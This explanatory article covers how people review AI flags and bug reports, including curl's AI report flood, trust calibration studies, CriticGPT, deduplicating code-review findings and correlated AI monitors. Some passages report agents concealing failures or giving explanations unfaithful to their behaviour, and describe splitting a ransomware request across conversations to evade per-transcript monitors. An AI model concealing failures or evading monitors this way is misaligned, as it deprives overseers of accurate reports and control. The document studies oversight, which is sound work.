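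Before he ended the rewards, Stenberg tried to make senders' reputations matter. He first asked them to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Most people who report a fault to curl have never done so before, and many use pseudonyms, so they have little reputation to lose. The Linux kernel instead gives experienced senders a shorter route. Under changes that Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* in May, people copy in the security team on their first few reports to a large group of maintainers, then write to the maintainers directly.

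Both projects also ask for a reproducer, a small program or script that makes the fault appear. Writing one used to take skill and time, which discouraged careless senders, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer still saves maintainers work, because it helps them confirm the fault and can become a test for the repair, but it no longer limits how many reports arrive. Stenberg also asks senders to write the first paragraph themselves, because he thinks anyone who can't explain a fault in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

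The kernel's new rules also list faults that do not count as security bugs, such as those that only an administrator could trigger. Most reports to the security team are ordinary bugs, and Tarreau warns that these use up capacity needed for other reports. But he also tells anyone who is unsure to report privately, because the team would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes a further rule that people should treat faults found with AI as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers. Torvalds reasons that other people with the same tools will find them anyway.

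AI triage would have to judge severity well, and the evidence from curl is discouraging. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. Including the 45 from November, six out of 50 were accepted. These systems were used to find faults, so a model built to sort other people's reports might do better. A project using one would still have to check some of its rejections to know how many real vulnerabilities it was losing.

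In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers rested and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. By late October they were overloaded again, and the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people without reducing it, and accepts that attackers will have longer to exploit those vulnerabilities. He would prefer the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers. During the July pause, only customers with a support contract kept their usual access to the team, but no new companies signed up for one.

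## How reviewers learn when to trust an AI flag

A curl maintainer who had learned from the AI scans of 2025 to dismiss such findings would have been badly wrong about the scan of November 2026. The maintainer could have discovered this only by checking findings that looked like a waste of time. Anyone who reviews automated flags has a version of this problem. Research on how people solve it comes from aviation psychology, tests of AI critics, and experiments in which people judge an AI system's answers.

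### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. People may also trust a working machine too little and reject it, as some paper-mill operators did when their employers installed automatic controllers.

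A reviewer's trust can match an AI's average accuracy and still be of little use. Suppose a code-review agent produces equal numbers of security and style findings, and 90 per cent of the security findings are correct but only 30 per cent of the style findings are. A developer who accepts 60 per cent of each kind matches the agent's average accuracy, but will dismiss many real security faults. The developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to its performance at a particular time. They also describe resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's ability changes.

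Trusting people still seem able to match their trust to a machine's reliability. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation spotted 53 per cent of a machine's failures, compared with 19 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

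An alarm system gives its user information when it sounds and also when it stays silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, use the word compliance for the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance for the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. (Studies of AI assistance usually use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on the AI system.)

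Ideally, compliance would depend on precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. In the earlier example of 100 code changes, eight of 12 flags were correct and 86 of 88 unflagged changes had no fault. A developer should therefore examine each flag critically but could feel fairly safe when a change has no flag. The figure of 86 out of 88 overstates the agent's skill, though, because 90 of the 100 changes had no fault to begin with.

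*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in half of 80 short trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

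Students whose alarm missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. But they kept watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, and their joystick control suffered. Students with the false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. Their joystick control also suffered before any alarm had sounded, although this alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. In this experiment, misses reduced only students' reliance on the alarm's silence, while false alarms also reduced their readiness to respond when it sounded. Students with false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

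Dixon and colleagues offer possible reasons why false alarms made people distrust silence. The interruptions may have distracted them, or they may have watched the gauge beforehand to judge the next alarm faster. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may make a machine seem unreliable in general. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it had only eight students in each group. At least one other experiment found that misses slightly reduce compliance too.

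The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers rarely get such feedback, and may learn of a fault that a code-review agent missed only months later, if ever. They could therefore go on assuming that code the agent hasn't flagged is sound, long after they have stopped trusting its comments.

### Why a lower acceptance rate can be an improvement

A reviewer can make a mistake by ignoring a correct flag or acting on a wrong one, and a change that reduces one error may increase the other. The table gives invented results for a reviewer who receives 100 flags, 60 of them correct, before and after learning to check them more carefully.

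| | Flag is correct | Flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Real problem recognised: 54 before, 51 after | Wrong flag obeyed: 30 before, 8 after |
| Reviewer rejects it | Real problem ignored: 6 before, 9 after | False alarm dismissed: 10 before, 32 after |

The acceptance rate falls from 84 to 59 per cent, while the number of right decisions rises from 64 to 83. A company that watched only the acceptance rate might think its reviewers were losing interest, since that could produce the same rate. A tired reviewer who accepted 59 per cent of flags at random would accept about 35 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, and make only 51 right decisions.

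Making more correct decisions doesn't always lead to a better outcome. The careful reviewer follows 22 fewer wrong flags but ignores three more real problems. If ignoring a real problem is more than about seven times as harmful as following a wrong flag, the old habit was better.

Obeying wrong flags is the usual sign of automation bias, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes as assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. The table can't identify this bias with certainty, because a reviewer may check a wrong flag thoroughly and still be fooled. A reviewer who accepts every flag unread will also look good as long as the flags are right.

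### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI tested whether people could use an AI critic's correct comments and discard its wrong ones (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and explained each one, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques like those the contractors ranked highly.

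Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of some bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries.

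Some contractors instead started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. The researchers judged the results on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. These joint reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the unaided ones. The contractors removed many bad comments without making the reviews noticeably less thorough, so they could evidently tell good comments from bad ones to some extent. But they also passed on some invented bugs they would probably not have reported alone.

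Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this trade-off. CriticGPT generated 28 versions of each critique, and a second model scored their quality. The system added a bonus for each passage of code that a version criticised, then chose the version with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more invented bugs. The researchers did not know which setting would help people most. For its later code-review agent, OpenAI favoured precision over recall to keep developers' trust, according to a summary by the software company ZenML (2025).

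CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This suggests that CriticGPT found real problems, but the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the first includes only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted problems that did not exist.

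*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that when the latest models review scientific papers, most of their criticisms concern the appendix, which human reviewers weigh differently from the main text. Earlier models did not show this bias. A criticism of the appendix may be correct, so a reader has to judge how much it matters as well as whether it is true.

AI criticism can be useful even when most people don't act on it. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at the AI conference ICLR in which an AI system offered feedback on about 20,000 peer reviews. Only 27 per cent of reviewers updated their reviews, but the updated reviews were 80 words longer and readers judged them more informative.

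### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Their own study looked for cases where people could contribute, then tested which parts of an AI critic's output helped them.

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view counted as the truth. The AI model checked every sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with its most common verdict, so it ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. People had outperformed the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less.

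The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the rest saw different parts of the model's output. The table shows the accuracy of three groups on those 280 sentences, split by whether the model's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
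| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent can be calculated from the other two figures in its row, because the model was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences. Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the model was right but misled them badly when it was wrong. Quoted evidence also helped when the model was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

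On these figures, raters who saw verdicts would do better than those who saw only evidence once the model's accuracy reached about 74 per cent. Above about 76 per cent, however, the model would do better alone. If people reacted in the same way to easier sentences, showing them the verdict would be the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

Other groups of raters received less help or more. A verdict alone did not clearly mislead raters, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a "debate" that gave raters one case for the sentence being accurate and another for it being inaccurate. Raters may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as any other form of help.

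Seeing the model's reasoning and verdicts hurt raters' performance when the model was wrong, and this finding has strong statistical support. Overall, raters who saw only evidence clearly outperformed unaided raters, but their lead over raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts could be due to chance. Every form of help also slowed raters down, so even good evidence uses up review capacity.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. The AI's verdicts and reasoning still misled these raters, so over-reliance was not simply due to a lack of effort.

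Evidence stopped helping raters as they gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 74.1 per cent on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3 per cent. Seeing the model's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, the 91.3 per cent accuracy from combining the model with raters who saw evidence, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

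A wider test found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about expert knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. Using confidence to divide the questions between people and GPT-5-mini gave 69.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and confidence did not identify those questions, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

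Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, but the model alone scored 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not clearly improve when the model was wrong. Splitting a question into parts and giving people the uncertain ones helped on several tasks, but did not help with detecting deception, the task closest to monitoring an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

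### Whether explanations prevent over-reliance

Having the system explain each flag could help correct misplaced trust. Lee and See give some support for this. They argue that people base trust on how well a machine has performed, how it works and what its designers intended, and that trust with several of these bases is more stable than trust with only one. A reviewer who understands why a system raised a flag should be better able to recognise when the reason does not apply.

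In the DeepMind study, a verdict misled people more when it came with the model's reasoning. Earlier work that Jain and colleagues review found a similar pattern in people judging disinformation. Written explanations could improve non-experts' accuracy, but they led to blind trust when the AI system was wrong. Explanations that contrast two possible answers reduced this over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct advice.

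Recchia and colleagues tested a similar approach with 192 people, who answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". First reading its arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

In their second study, however, researching the model's answer online after reading it made participants more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. In the DeepMind study, the raters who benefited from evidence never saw a verdict. Perhaps evidence helps people who have not yet formed a view, while those who already have an answer in mind look for support for it. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation, but it would also explain why asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

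A shared explanation can also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes an exercise in which four people who had read the same AI critique scored a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. If it did, asking several people to judge the same flag would protect less than it seems to, because they could all make the same mistake.

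An AI agent's explanation of its own actions may also mislead reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, and that agents sometimes conceal failures. A reviewer who studied such an explanation carefully could be less well informed than one who looked at the record of what the agent did.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a company needs to know what share of correct flags reviewers accept and what share of wrong ones. The larger the gap, the better reviewers are at telling correct flags from wrong ones. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who were given false alarms accepted 93 per cent of true alarms and 35 per cent of false ones, a gap of 58 percentage points.

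The same calculation shows something in the DeepMind results that accuracy alone does not. Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so a rater who was wrong when the model was wrong had generally agreed with it.

| What raters saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71% | 39% | 33 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 36% | 43 |
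| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | about 31 |

Unaided raters could not see the verdict, so their figures show how often their own judgement matched it. Reasoning and verdicts made raters agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and only the evidence made them better at telling which it was.

Many systems also attach a confidence or severity level to each flag, so a company can compare acceptance at each level. If 90 per cent of high-confidence flags and 30 per cent of low-confidence flags are correct, a reviewer who accepts 60 per cent of both has poor resolution. But the stated confidence has to be accurate, and in Xu and colleagues' study it was not.

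### Planted errors and their cost

All these measures require knowing which flags are correct, and in ordinary work nobody knows until a person has checked. One solution is to plant cases with known answers. A wrong flag on sound code tests whether reviewers accept wrong flags, and a correct flag on a known fault tests whether they dismiss correct ones. A known fault with no flag tests whether they rely too much on the absence of a flag.

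In an experiment described in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that made spelling and grammar mistakes at a fixed rate, so the researchers could see which ones people let through. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI agents' work as a routine check on the people who oversee them. If someone misses too many, the organisation could give them a break, different work or more training.

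Testing reviewers with planted wrong flags takes a lot of their time. If a reviewer accepts about 20 per cent of wrong flags, measuring that share to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 planted flags. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours of work. If one flag in 20 were planted and the reviewer read 48 flags a day, the measurement would take five weeks. Reliably detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would take about 290 planted flags before the change and as many after it, or nearly 100 hours of work. Pooling results across a team means each person has to read fewer planted flags, but it can hide one reviewer who has stopped checking.

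Realistic errors are also expensive to make. OpenAI paid skilled contractors to write bugs for CriticGPT, but those bugs were still more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the ones ChatGPT made by itself. A reviewer's score on planted bugs may therefore be a poor guide to how many natural ones they catch. In live software, someone also has to keep planted faults from reaching users and prevent anyone from damaging working code in response to a planted flag.

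Planting flags changes the queue being measured. Planted wrong flags could add to the distrust that false alarms already cause. Planted correct flags have the opposite effect, which can be large. In the earlier example of an AI monitor with 0.2 per cent precision, if one flag in 20 were a planted case of misbehaviour, the share of flags showing misbehaviour would rise to about 5 per cent. Reviewers might stay more alert, but nearly every case they found would be planted, and they could learn to recognise the planted ones.

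Reviewers may also object. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A gentler alternative is to have a second person recheck a random sample of past decisions. This relies on naturally occurring errors and adds no false items to the queue, but it takes the second person's time and misses any error that both people make.

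### Whether oversight weakens with use

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight weakens with use, building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets fewer chances to look for evidence or solve problems, and over time may lose the skill to notice that something is wrong.

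They add that training could make this worse. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people over-rely on AI advice, as the DeepMind experiment also found. Their evidence for loss of skill includes the automation studies mentioned earlier, developers' own accounts, and early signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. It includes no measurements of people who review flags. The training loop is a prediction that the paper presents only as a possibility.

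The DeepMind raters improved with experience. Across all 1,918 sentences, unaided individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the last. Many of them had been checking facts themselves instead of approving an AI system's work, and the pool of raters may have changed between rounds, so this doesn't refute the argument. The improvement is consistent with one remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is for reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI help. A team that spent one day in ten this way would have a tenth less time to read flags, and nobody has yet measured how much skill that would preserve.

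## Removing findings that other checks already report

Reviewers spend some of their limited time on findings that another program has already reported. Most software projects run deterministic checks, such as compilers and tests, on every proposed change. These programs follow fixed rules and give the same answer on the same input. When a check fails, the author usually has to fix the fault before merging the change, whether or not an AI comment mentions it. Under Trębacz and colleagues' proposed rule for when to show a comment, one that repeats this finding has negative value even if it is certain to be correct, because it saves nothing and takes time to read. Repeated findings may also make people respond less to new ones, as they seem to with medical reminders.

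AI agents also repeat one another's findings. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 16 per cent of respondents saw duplicate AI comments at least half the time. Fifty-five per cent had run several agents or passes on one pull request, or had seen others do so, and interviewees said these multiple reviews sometimes catch the same issue. Deduplication drops or merges findings that report the same problem.

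### What each check settles

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Whether the code follows the language's grammar and refers to things that exist | Whether the program does what its author intended |
| Type checker | Whether each function receives the kind of value it expects, such as a number and not text | Whether the value makes sense |
| Linter | Whether the code breaks a fixed rule about style or suspicious patterns | Whether breaking the rule does any harm here |
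| Test | Whether the program gives the expected result for particular inputs | What happens with other inputs, and why a test failed |
| Secret scanner | Whether the code contains text that looks like a password or access key | Whether the key still works, and whether there are secrets in unfamiliar formats |

Tests and linters complement each other. The teaching text *Code Quality* describes a program that loads a library and never uses it. The program works and passes every test, but a linter reports the wasted line.

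An AI comment about anything in the middle column is usually redundant and may be less reliable than the check. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison on Python and Java code in which linters were generally more accurate than language models at enforcing style rules. The models did better on rules that depended on context, which are closer to the right-hand column.

Redundant comments also make a tool look better than it is. Authors fix type errors because the type checker blocks their change, but a company that counts edits after each comment will credit the AI agent with the fix. An agent that only repeated failed checks could have an action rate near 100 per cent without helping anyone.

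### How 40 findings become 17

Suppose several code-review agents produce 40 findings on a change to an online shop. The numbers here are illustrative.

Deduplication starts with the deterministic checks, which have to run on the exact version of the code that the agents reviewed. A program records each failure and which checks ran. Some tests fail at random, so the program repeats a failed test before accepting the result.

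The program then puts every finding, from checks and agents alike, into one format. Four of the records might look like this:

| Source | Place | Kind of fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Cart file, line 88 | Wrong type | A function expects a number but receives text |
| Agent A | Cart file, lines 85–90 | Wrong type | The quantity arrives from the web form as text |
| Agent B | Cart file, line 88 | Missing limit | A customer can order −2 items |
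| Agent C | Payment file, line 12 | Wrong total | A negative quantity reduces the bill |

Next, the program looks for agents' findings that match a failed check in both location and kind of fault. Agent A's finding matches the type checker's. Agent B's finding is about the same line but a different fault, so a program that compared only line numbers would wrongly delete it.

In this example, 14 of the 40 findings match a failed check. The program drops 12 of these because they add nothing. The other two explain why a test failed, which the author might otherwise need an hour to work out. The program merges these two with the test results, so the author reads the failure and its likely cause together.

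That leaves 26 findings, some of which restate one another. Agents B and C describe the same missing limit, though they point to different files and name different kinds of fault. Matching findings by location and kind of fault would miss this duplicate, so a person or, more often, a language model has to compare the explanations. Suppose the 26 findings describe 17 faults, 11 of them reported once and six several times. Merging removes nine restatements and leaves one entry per fault, with the clearest explanation and a list of all the places affected.

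If the program merges any two findings that look alike, a chain of near-matches can pull unrelated faults into one entry. Comparing each finding with the entry's main description makes this less likely. Doubtful cases should stay separate, because merging two different faults may hide one of them, while listing one fault twice wastes a few minutes.

When the author revises the change, the agents review it again and can repeat settled points in different words. The program therefore compares new findings with the earlier list. Because edits shift line numbers, it has to match the surrounding code too. If the author gave a reason for declining a finding and the relevant code hasn't changed, the program leaves it out. If the code has changed, the program should report the finding, because a later edit can bring a fault back, as in Alenezi's example of a function that checks quantities. In Newman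 and colleagues' survey, 34 per cent of those asked how they used AI for review had it check whether authors had dealt with earlier comments. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation suggests the blunter rule of reporting only important findings after the first review.

At five minutes a finding, the author's reading time falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes. The real saving would be smaller, because people can often recognise a repeat quickly.

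However, removing these findings may make the agents' precision appear to fall. Suppose all 14 findings that repeat a check are correct, along with half of the others. Precision is 68 per cent before deduplication (27 of 40) and 50 per cent afterwards (13 of 26). Reviewers could conclude that the agents have got worse, even though deduplication removed only correct findings that other checks had already reported.

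### Instructions in advance and filters afterwards

A company can also try to prevent repeats by telling the AI model what not to report. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample instruction file for its review agents that excludes "Anything CI already enforces: lint, formatting, type errors". CI, or continuous integration, automatically runs a project's checks on each change.

Cherny's *Code Review Plugin*, written for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, lists "Issues linters will catch" among the false positives it filters out. That label is misleading, because these findings can be correct but redundant. A company that counted them as false would underestimate its agent's precision.

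Instructions to leave out what other checks report can also be inconsistent. skills.sh's *code-review* tells agents to ignore anything a linter will catch and not to run the linter to verify it, so the model has to guess what the linter would report. But *code-review* also asks for type errors and missing imports, which a type checker or compiler would normally report. skills.sh's *avoiding-false-positives*, by contrast, tells agents to drop anything a linter or type checker will catch. Which instruction is better depends on whether the project runs a type checker.

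Advance instructions save the model from writing up findings that a program would later delete. But they exclude a whole category of fault, even when the corresponding check isn't working. If somebody has switched off the type checker, or set it to skip a folder, neither the checker nor the agents will report type errors in the affected code. The author sees no warnings and may assume that the code is sound.

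A filter that runs afterwards can avoid this by dropping a finding only if a check has reported the same fault on this version of the code. If the type checker didn't run, the agents' type errors stay in the list. The filter can also save the findings it drops, so that somebody can recheck a sample. However, the filter costs more to run, and it can match findings wrongly.

Many systems combine the two methods, including Anthropic's code-review agent. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes another tool, which filters out false positives and known issues using rules that users can adjust. A project that prefers advance instructions could generate new ones for each change, listing only the checks that ran.

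If agents keep reporting the same kind of mistake, the project may need a new check. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that when a review flags a mistake for the second time, the team should add the correction to its standing instructions so that later reviews catch it. A linter rule would catch it more cheaply and consistently, if somebody can state the rule precisely. In *Stop burning tokens on code review*, the developer Swizec describes using AI agents to enforce his team's coding rules. He sometimes spent longer on their comments than on the code, recalls a bill of about $1,000 in one day, and came to prefer custom linters.

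### Language models as filters for static analysis

Some deterministic checks produce far more false alarms than the AI agents whose findings they would replace. A static analyser looks for faults in code without running it, and often warns about sequences of events that could never happen. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 warnings from static analysers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reviewers there had confirmed 105 as real bugs and rejected 328. Checking one warning by hand took 10 to 20 minutes.

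When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 4 about each warning, it removed only 26 per cent of the false ones and lost 17 per cent of the real bugs. Another method also gave the model the analyser's information about how the program could reach the fault. With four different models, this method removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false warnings but still lost 12 to 25 per cent of the real bugs.

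With Claude, this method would leave about 112 of the 433 warnings and lose about 13 real bugs. At 15 minutes a warning, it would save reviewers about 80 hours, or roughly six hours for each bug lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bug could do. Du and colleagues conclude that, with DeepSeek-R1, the method could replace a round of human review "without compromising reliability". That seems too generous, because the DeepSeek-R1 version lost 14 per cent of the real bugs.

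A safer design leaves the final decision to an analyser. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a small program containing the suspicious code and the context it needs. A second, more precise analyser then checks whether the fault can occur in that program. The system drops a warning only if the analyser rules the fault out and further checks find no sign that the model omitted anything important.

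Li and colleagues tested this system on 200 warnings about Android driver code, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. With each of four models, it removed 49 to 64 per cent of the false warnings and lost none of the bugs. Other systems, in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision, lost 28 to 45 per cent of the bugs. These systems still had slightly higher overall accuracy, because false warnings outnumbered bugs four to one. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a filter when losing a bug is worse than reading a false warning. Because the test included only 40 bugs, the safer design's true loss rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

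One of those bugs shows why a convincing explanation isn't enough to dismiss a warning. The driver rejected any number above 16, so the code that followed looked safe. But a very large negative number could pass the check and then turn into 17 when the program shortened it from 64 bits to 32. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning.

Giving a model the results of other checks can also affect what it finds for itself. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models from four vendors to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a static analyser, some true and some invented. A false note that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered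 accuracy, because the models often looked for the safeguard and found it.

A misconfigured check could therefore miss a fault and also reassure the AI agent that would otherwise have found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance, so hiding the analyser's results from the agents until after their review might reduce accuracy only slightly. The study covered single functions and specific claims about safeguards, and a general message that all tests have passed might have less effect. Liu and Gao also had a model verify each note separately and then showed it the notes that had failed. When the notes were false reassurances, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant.

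AI findings can also contradict a check. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study of Java code review in which the model's comments sometimes conflicted with the static analyser's findings. A deduplication program should keep both findings when they conflict, because at least one is wrong and a person may need to find out which.

### When agreement is information

Removing duplicate findings loses information if it hides that two sources agree. At Tencent, 24 per cent of the analyser's warnings were real, compared with 83 per cent of those the Claude-based method also accepted. The agreement was informative because the two systems tended to make different mistakes. If two agents share the same model and instructions, the second report may add almost nothing.

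A formula shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose n monitors each give a run a suspicion score, their errors have the same variance s², and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n scores has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging m independent monitors would give s²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent monitors:

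m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five monitors and a correlation r of 0.8, m is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more monitors hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. With a correlation of 0.2, five monitors are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

Correlation matters just as much for yes-or-no flags. If two monitors each wrongly flag a share f of harmless runs, and their errors have correlation r, both flag a share f² + rf(1 − f). When f is 5 per cent and the errors are independent, both monitors flag 0.25 per cent of harmless runs. With a correlation of 0.8, both flag about 4 per cent, so requiring them to agree removes only about a fifth of one monitor's false alarms.

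Language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results come from general test questions and a task of screening job applicants, so they don't give a value of r for AI monitors or code-review agents.

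Code review offers only indirect evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on bugs that people had confirmed. Using several agents improved performance by 4.7 per cent at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore the code improved it by up to 5.8 per cent at 1.1 times the cost. The small gain from extra agents is consistent with their mostly finding and missing the same bugs, but it could have other causes.

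People often treat repeated evidence as if it were independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from four computers' independent guesses. One group saw all four guesses, while another saw the first computer's guess and three averages, each combining that guess with one of the others.

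Suppose the first computer guesses 80 and the other three guess 20, so the average is 35. The second group would see 80, 50, 50 and 50, from which they could work out the original guesses. Someone who simply averages what they see gets 57.5, because the first guess is included in all four numbers. Many participants made this kind of mistake, although most could do the arithmetic needed to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the shared guess had a large effect on their estimates.

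A reviewer who reads that five agents reported a fault could mistake their reports for five independent pieces of evidence. Merging the reports into one entry removes the repetition, but the reviewer could still give too much weight to the number of agents. The entry could name the source of each report, for example "three runs of the same model" or "one model and one failed test", so that the reviewer can judge how independent the reports are.

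### Patterns that appear only across transcripts

Some problems in AI agents' work show up only when someone compares many transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, gives the example of a person who asks an AI model for a script that encrypts files and, in a separate conversation, for a page demanding payment to recover them. Each request can look harmless, but the script and the page together make ransomware. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could miss this, however good its judgement.

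The Meerkat system first sorts similar transcripts into groups and subgroups. An AI agent then searches the groups for sets of transcripts that together break a rule written in plain English. It scores each transcript by how likely it is to belong to such a set, so investigators know where to start reading.

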